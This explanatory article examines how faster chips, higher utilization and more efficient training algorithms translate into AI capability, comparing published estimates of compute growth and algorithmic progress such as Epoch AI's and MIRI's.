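# Do faster hardware and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable?

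## What is the difference between a faster computer, a better algorithm and a more capable AI?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on computation, which faster processors and better algorithms can both speed up. An algorithm is a step-by-step method of calculation, and a more efficient one reaches the same result with fewer operations. Either kind of speed-up lets a developer do the same work sooner or for less money. An AI system becomes more capable when it can do something it could not do before, such as prove a harder theorem or finish a longer programming job. Speed-ups can make AI more capable in only a few ways, and some do not make it more capable at all. People often treat speed-ups and capability gains as the same thing, and the two have risen together for more than a decade.

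### Training and running a language model

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very long arithmetic formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training searches for good parameter values. The training program runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that follows, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

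The model's loss is its average error in predicting text, so lower is better. The loss on one token is usually defined as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. It falls to 0.69 at a probability of one half and to zero at a probability of one. Once the loss is low enough, developers begin post-training, using further examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

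Running the trained model is called inference, and its parameters stay fixed during this stage. The model takes in the user's text, produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write pages of intermediate reasoning this way before they answer.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it, including any reasoning before the answer. A processor's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The word "compute" on its own can be ambiguous, since people also use it for processor speed and for the chips themselves. A company with "ten times the compute" may have ten times the chips but never have trained a model ten times as large.

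By a common rule of thumb, a standard model, where every parameter takes part in every prediction, uses about two operations per parameter to process one token. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because calculating the corrections takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

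### Accelerating an algorithm and scaling it

Suppose a developer trains that model on a cluster of chips that sustains 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The run takes 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours. A cluster twice as fast performs the same steps on the same text in under 17 hours. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the developer gets a model with the same parameters and the same loss, about 17 hours earlier.

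The developer could instead run the faster cluster for the full 33 hours. It would then perform 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model of about 14 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens. This is called scaling. The recipe is unchanged, but the model is bigger and is trained on more data. Training produces different parameters, normally with a lower loss. The chips are identical in both cases, so the new model results from the decision to do more arithmetic with them.

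During inference, too, a faster chip returns the same answer in less time, and the answer improves only if somebody uses the saved time to have the model reason further.

### Four uses of a speed-up

A developer whose computation becomes ten times faster or cheaper can take the benefit in several ways, alone or in combination:

- get the same result sooner, so that a ten-day training run ends in one day, or a reply arrives in one second where it used to take ten;
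- get the same result for less money;
- run ten copies of a model for the price of one;
- carry out a computation that was previously unaffordable, such as a training run ten times as large or ten times as much reasoning per question.

Running a model faster or more cheaply does not change its outputs. It may matter a great deal commercially, and a cheaper model reaches people who could not afford an expensive one, but the model still cannot solve the problems it could not solve before. Tasks with deadlines are a partial exception. A program that steers a car is useless if its decisions arrive late, so speed can determine whether it does the job at all, even though the decisions themselves are no better.

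Each extra copy of an AI has exactly the abilities of the original, but a group of copies can do more than one if the job divides into parts, or if someone can check many attempts and keep the one that succeeded. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can manage, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Extra copies therefore help far more with the mathematics problems than with the debugging.

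Speed increases capability most directly when developers use it to run larger computations, which they have done in both training and inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most improvement before 2025 came from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training. Since then, a growing part has come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

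Finishing sooner can also make AI more capable indirectly, by speeding up research. A team that gets an experiment's result in an afternoon instead of a week can try its next idea days earlier. Experiments use most of the compute in AI companies' development work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Running experiments faster does not change an existing model's outputs, but its successor may arrive earlier or be better.

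AI systems now do some of this research themselves. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. A shortage of compute can block the middle step, because ideas need testing whether they come from people or AI. Davidson notes that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting that limit, but thinks it plausible that compute will become a limit later. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power, each one-point gain on a composite index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of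 coding agents is 9%, and rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and several of its inputs are guesses, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

### What a better algorithm changes

Some software improvements only make a computation run faster. If a programmer rewrites a low-level routine so that the chips spend less time idle, the same arithmetic finishes sooner, just as it would on faster chips. The chip's capacity limits these gains, so if a routine already uses half of that capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

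In AI, a "more efficient algorithm" usually means a changed training recipe that produces a different model with the same level of performance, using fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. As a simple measure, they use the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report that better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Time can stand in for compute only if the hardware stays the same, since a faster chip would also shorten the run.

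A developer can use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. The research group Epoch AI gives an example of the second: gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, though both took the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because better training data can produce the same effect as a better method.

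Researchers use two quantities to put hardware and algorithms on one scale. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one's results. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

Training the 10-billion-parameter model took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose researchers then find a method three times as efficient, and the developer also doubles its hardware and trains for the same 33 hours. The new run performs 2.4 × 10²² operations, each worth three of the old ones, so its effective compute is 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, six times the original figure. A developer using the old method would need that much computation to train an equally good model. The new model isn't necessarily six times as capable, and "six times as capable" may not mean anything definite.

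Multiplying three by two assumes that the new method is equivalent to three times as much compute at every size of training run. Epoch AI explains this with a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis multiplies the amount. Each method has a rising line, and the new method's line is to the left of the old one's. The multiplication is correct if the lines are parallel, but if the new line is steeper, the gap widens as the runs grow. The reduction in compute at a modest level of capability then differs from the compute-equivalent gain at a high one, and no single figure describes the method.

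Developers usually measure the gain from a new algorithm on small trial runs, because large ones cost too much. If the factor of three was measured this way, the same method might be worth a factor of five at full scale, which makes the total gain ten, or only one and a half, which makes it three. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the two gains as a working assumption, but they cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at the largest scales.

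### Measuring capability

Loss is a precise measure of how well a model predicts text, but few people care about that for its own sake. Benchmarks measure something closer to what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as graduate-level science questions to answer or bugs to fix in real software. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, and scores at either end don't show which models are better.

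The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to get round this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The paper fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between ECI scores are meaningful.

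The main weakness of the index is that it reduces many abilities to one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software repair benchmark than its overall capability predicted. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A large gain in one skill can therefore appear as a small gain in the index.

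METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them, runs the model on the same tasks several times, and finds where a curve fitted to the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time rises, crosses 50%. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the figure does not carry over to other work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. On its usual software-type tasks, METR estimated a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. When METR added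 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

Despite its name, the time horizon does not measure how fast or how long an AI system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR gives them no credit for speed. Faster chips alone would not change a system's time horizon, unless METR's time limit had been cutting its attempts short. The measure is therefore well suited to distinguishing capability from speed.

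Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always represent equal improvements in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

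## How fast is computing power growing, and how much of it reaches AI models?

Developers can train larger models, or run them for longer, only if they have more computing power. The supply has grown quickly, but published growth rates range from about 1.5-fold to fivefold a year because they are for different things. Most come from Epoch AI, which keeps databases of chips, data centres and models. Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics, also used Epoch AI's data for its figure on notable models, such as those that set a record or came into wide use.

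| What is measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| The same, including earlier sales | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest single AI data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold to date for running agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5 months |
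| Training compute of notable models | since 2010 | 4.3× | 6 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.5× | 21 months |

Chip sales are the broadest measure of supply. Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the chip most AI companies were buying in 2023. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold that year, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

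The older seven-month doubling comes from the same kind of sales data, but Epoch AI fitted that trend from 2022 onwards, so the surge of 2023 raises the average growth rate. Epoch AI calculated the other seven-month figure in the table from the record for the largest data centre, not from total sales. That record can grow faster than the world's supply if companies put more of their chips in one place. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. This matches the latest sales figure by coincidence, since they studied individual machines over a mostly earlier period.

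Better chips account for less than half of the growth in the supply of AI computing power. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Performance per dollar rose 23% in 2024 and another 91% in 2025, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Between 2023 and 2025, annual spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose about 2.3-fold, so buyers got roughly twelve times as much computing power. Pilz and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading supercomputers. Hardware cost doubled every year while performance rose about 2.5-fold, so performance per dollar improved by only about a quarter annually.

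Training compute has grown faster than chip sales. Developers can sustain this for a while by using more of the world's chips in each training run and running them for longer, but they can't keep increasing either indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that the build-out of computing capacity would have to accelerate for training compute to keep growing at its past pace, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

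The record for the largest known training run may already reflect this. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The highest estimate is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The record has less than doubled in 14 months, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by more than six. However, about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so larger runs may be missing.

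### How much of the supply goes into training

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) were together using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Chip makers had by then sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the five were using roughly 40% of that total. Google and Meta, for example, own far more chips than their frontier laboratories use. Both run other AI applications on the rest, and Google also rents some out.

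The laboratories' use of computing power has grown faster than the supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Only a small part of this computing power goes into the final training run, which produces the released model. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development than for serving users, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between the two. OpenAI and other laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. If experiments still took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, as estimated for 2024, final runs would have used about 5% of the company's total compute.

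A rough calculation from the computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra gives a similar answer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If they all worked on one model at 40% of that speed, they would perform the 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations needed to train GPT-6 Astra in about 16 days, or 4% of a year.

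This means a laboratory could train a much larger model without buying more chips if it were willing to stop its experiments or serve fewer customers. But it finds better methods through experiments, and customers' use is growing too. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### From advertised speed to useful work

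Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. The 40% assumed above is typical of large training runs. Meta, for example, reported between 38% and 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Most of the lost time is spent moving data.

Some of that movement is between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. The 10-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes up 20 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. To produce one token for one user, an H100 has to read every parameter from memory, which takes about 6 milliseconds at its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, about 20 billion operations, takes 0.02 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would answer no faster.

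Utilization improves when the chip works on many tokens at once, because it can read each parameter from memory once and use it for all of them. Training does this with large batches of text, and companies that serve models group many users' requests together. Grouping helps less with AI agents, which build up long records of their own work, because the chip has to read each agent's record separately for every new token.

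A chip's value for running agents depends heavily on its memory and its links to other chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimated the capacity of the world's AI chips with an index that accounts for both. Capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the same chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference. Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow.

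In training, communication between chips is often the larger problem. Thousands of chips typically work on different parts of a batch of text, and they must combine their corrections to the parameters before starting the next batch. If the model is too large for one chip's memory, the chips must pass intermediate results to each other as well. When a developer doubles the number of chips without enlarging the batch, each chip does half as much arithmetic per batch, but communication takes about as long as before. Meta's utilization fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384.

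Without continual engineering work, utilization would fall much further as clusters grew and chips became faster, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. The comment disputes an estimate that such engineering had made training up to 20 times more efficient. It cites published utilization figures for large training runs, which varied by less than a factor of two over six years. On this view, most optimization at scale only offsets growing communication overhead.

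The two positions are closer than they look. On a fixed set of chips, careful engineering may well make a hasty first version many times faster. But suppose a company's utilization was 40% last year and is still 40% on a cluster five times as large. Its engineers may have solved hard problems to keep it there, yet the whole gain will appear in the statistics as additional hardware. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% would add at most a factor of 2.5.

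### Amdahl's law

Even a large improvement to one routine may hardly shorten the whole computation. If a routine takes up a fraction *p* of the original running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. The term 1 − *p* is the time spent on everything else, which stays the same, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the routine's own time. For example, FlashAttention computes attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another, about three times as fast. If attention takes a fifth of the training time, the whole run is only 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/3) ≈ 1.15 times as fast.

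In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind reported results from AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. Google used it to speed up a kernel (a low-level routine that runs directly on the chip) that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

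From these two numbers we can estimate how much of the training time the kernel took. If the original time is 1, the new time is 0.99, so

(1 − *p*) + *p*/1.23 = 0.99, which gives *p* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053.

The kernel therefore accounted for about 5% of training time. This estimate is rough because a reduction that rounds to 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put *p* between about 3% and 8%. At 5%, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only 5%. Saving 1% is still worth about $1 million on a $100 million run, but Google gets essentially the same model slightly sooner.

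### Why GPT-2 became cheaper to train

The cost of training GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, shows how these factors combine. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. The lower figure is the price of renting 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week at $8 an hour each. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size, with the same accuracy on a sentence-completion test, for $672. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, divides the fall into three parts:

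- **Hardware.** A dollar bought roughly ten times as many operations per second in 2024 as in 2019.
- **Fewer operations.** Karpathy's run needed about a third as many. It used about 30 billion tokens of carefully selected text, while OpenAI's is thought to have used about 100 billion, going over the same text around ten times.
- **A residual.** Whatever remains should come from better utilization and other gains that do not reduce the number of operations.

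If we start from $50,000, the residual is 50,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.5. Gundlach gives 2.25, which you get by using a hardware factor of 11, the more exact figure in the post's appendix.

That hardware factor is probably too high. Gundlach compares 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour in 2019 with 1,979 trillion for $3.44 an hour on an H100 in 2024. But at 16-bit precision an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion only with a feature that skips zeros arranged in a particular pattern, which ordinary training does not use. Its normal 16-bit peak is 989 trillion, so the hardware factor should be about 5.5, and the residual roughly doubles:

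| Hardware factor | Residual from $43,000 | Residual from $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The larger residual is plausible. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The devices OpenAI is thought to have used could have performed about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week, which implies a utilization of about 11%. The same calculation for Karpathy's run gives about 40%, in line with Meta's figures.

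The least certain input is how many passes OpenAI's training run made over its text. Other accounts put it at 12, 20 or 100. Gundlach rejects 20 because the residual would then fall below one, meaning that utilization had got worse. But with a hardware factor of 5.5, 20 passes leave a residual of about 2, so that objection no longer applies. Gundlach also warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, in which case the residual could be negligible or larger than any figure in the table.

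If utilization did rise from about 11% to 40%, no later improvement can repeat that gain, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest begun in 2024 to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible, is consistent with this limit. The contestants started from highly optimized software, and better use of the hardware has since made training only about 1.1 times as fast. Almost all the rest of the speedup has come from needing fewer operations.

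## How fast are AI algorithms becoming more efficient?

AI developers also get more out of each operation by improving their algorithms and training data. Researchers usually measure this as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from about threefold to 60-fold a year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²³ at the low rate and less than 5 × 10¹⁹ at the high rate, which is far less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

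### Two ways to measure it

One method measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. Researchers list the models that have reached the score and pick out each one that used less compute than any before it. They then fit a line to these models' compute over time to estimate the rate. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁴ FLOP and another used 10²² FLOP two years later, the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

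In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated how fast image classification algorithms were becoming more efficient, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They re-implemented popular open-source models and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 15 or 16 months.

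The other method fits a formula to many models at once, including models that never reached the same score. The formula relates performance to model size, the amount of data and the date. Any improvement that growth in size and data can't explain counts as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with how economists estimate technical progress, as the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain.

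Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, applied this second method to more than a hundred computer vision models and found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, more compute and better algorithms each account for about 45% of the progress in image classification, and larger datasets account for the other 10%.

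### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data, and error on one of three standard collections of text. All of these were available for about 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023.

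They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model and its dataset:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. A, B, α and β are constants.

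To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the date:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates of progress. If *b* were 0.5, a model trained on 10 billion tokens two years after the reference year would do as well as a model from the reference year trained on 27 billion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data doubled every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

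The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year (usually rounded to three), with an interval of about 1.8- to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a matching range of 2- to 6-fold. Epoch AI has since updated the data and given a much wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold.

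Ho and colleagues checked the central estimate by trying about 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents change over time, and testing each on models they had left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months, close to the central estimate, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They found no strong evidence that progress had sped up over the period.

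The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to it from earlier designs gave the same improvement as multiplying compute by about 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of average progress.

More compute still contributed more than better algorithms. Extrapolating the trend, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each factor adds when combined with the others, to attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The split depends heavily on which models one compares. Algorithms account for about 41% of the gain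 from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but about 7% of the gain from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3.

The 22,000-fold figure is less reliable than the yearly rate. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because early researchers never trained their models with enough compute for such a large gain to appear. Algorithms and compute also improved together over these years, which makes their effects hard to separate.

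### Newer and faster estimates

Later studies replaced loss with benchmark scores. In their 2025 paper on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues modelled a system's capability as

C = k · log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They took k from three families of Meta's Llama models and then measured how fast b rose among models that set capability records. On the paper's scale, b rose by 0.297 a year and k was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

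This estimate is fragile because each Llama family contained only four models, and the Llama 2 models alone give about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give about 20-fold. The overall range is 1- to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to ninefold when the analysis instead uses the models with the best algorithmic quality for their date, whether or not they set capability records.

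The highest estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) returns to the fixed-score method for models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It fits a separate line for each score level. The weighted average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, is about 60-fold a year, while the median is 16-fold. The author forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

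In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence. His best guess was that AI algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This estimate counts all training compute, including post-training. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute, gives a lower figure of 2 to 5 times a year.

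A more recent estimate is lower still, at about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated it as a weighted average of four earlier results. The paper gives half the weight to a study of inference prices and divides the rest equally among the 2022 vision study, the 2024 language study and an experimental estimate of improvements that help equally at every scale. The average excludes both of the faster, benchmark-based estimates of training efficiency, so it is not evidence against them.

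| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Matching AlexNet on images | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classification | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, record-setting models | 6× | 1–50× |
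| MIRI, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, cheapest model at each score | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, for a forecast of 20×) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Average of four earlier estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or people. They did in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth affected the results more than uncertainty about all other inputs combined.

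### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is how much a leading developer gains from better methods when building something new. Catch-up progress should be faster, because a follower knows the goal is reachable, may know some of the methods, and can train on the leading model's answers. The first developer to reach a score may also have used more compute than necessary, which would make later savings look larger.

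Catch-up is still the relevant rate for some purposes, such as regulation. Governments can restrict dangerous models by regulating training runs above a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* points out that they would have to keep lowering that threshold as methods improved, and that eventually a small cluster that nobody monitors might be enough to train a dangerous model.

The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study includes only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training has since become much more important, and Epoch AI estimates the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The rate for the whole process is therefore probably higher. But reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a comparison of training compute doesn't include.

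Finally, loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark tests selected skills. A developer who trains a model on thousands of worked math problems may greatly improve its math score while barely changing its loss on Wikipedia articles. Recent estimates use benchmarks that developers care about, so they should show faster progress than the 2024 study even if nothing else had changed.

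Nearly all these estimates also assume that an improvement is worth the same at every size of training run, which scaling experiments contradict.

### Objections to the estimates

In the 2024 study's formula, all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that developers below the frontier differ substantially in compute efficiency.

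The direction of the error depends on whether laboratories with better algorithms use more compute or less. If they use more, the fit attributes to scale some of the improvement that came from algorithms, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If their algorithms let them use less, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated the same effect with dataset size instead of compute, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between algorithmic quality and dataset size produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

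Whitfill also offers some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If the fit understates the benefit of data ninefold, it overstates the growth rate of efficiency ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Anson Ho has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

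The ninefold figure is probably much too large, because the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. Ho and colleagues generally left the irreducible loss E out of the formulas they fitted, so their exponent describes the total loss. Suppose E is 1.7 and a shortage of data adds 0.3. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data cuts the 0.3 to 0.23, and the total falls from 2.0 to 1.93. A formula without E needs an exponent of only about 0.05 for the same fall. Leaving out E shrinks the exponent and the apparent yearly improvement in the same proportion, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, hardly changes.

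Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, but the more general objection doesn't depend on it. Nobody knows whether laboratories with better algorithms used more or less compute than was typical at the time, so the true rate could be well above or below the estimate. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms independently.

Missing data is a problem for every recent estimate. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, and Epoch AI found too little public information on post-training compute to estimate a trend. These gaps can distort the fixed-score method in particular. If the first model to reach a score has no compute estimate, the line has to start from a later model. If that model used more compute, as it may have, the line falls too steeply.

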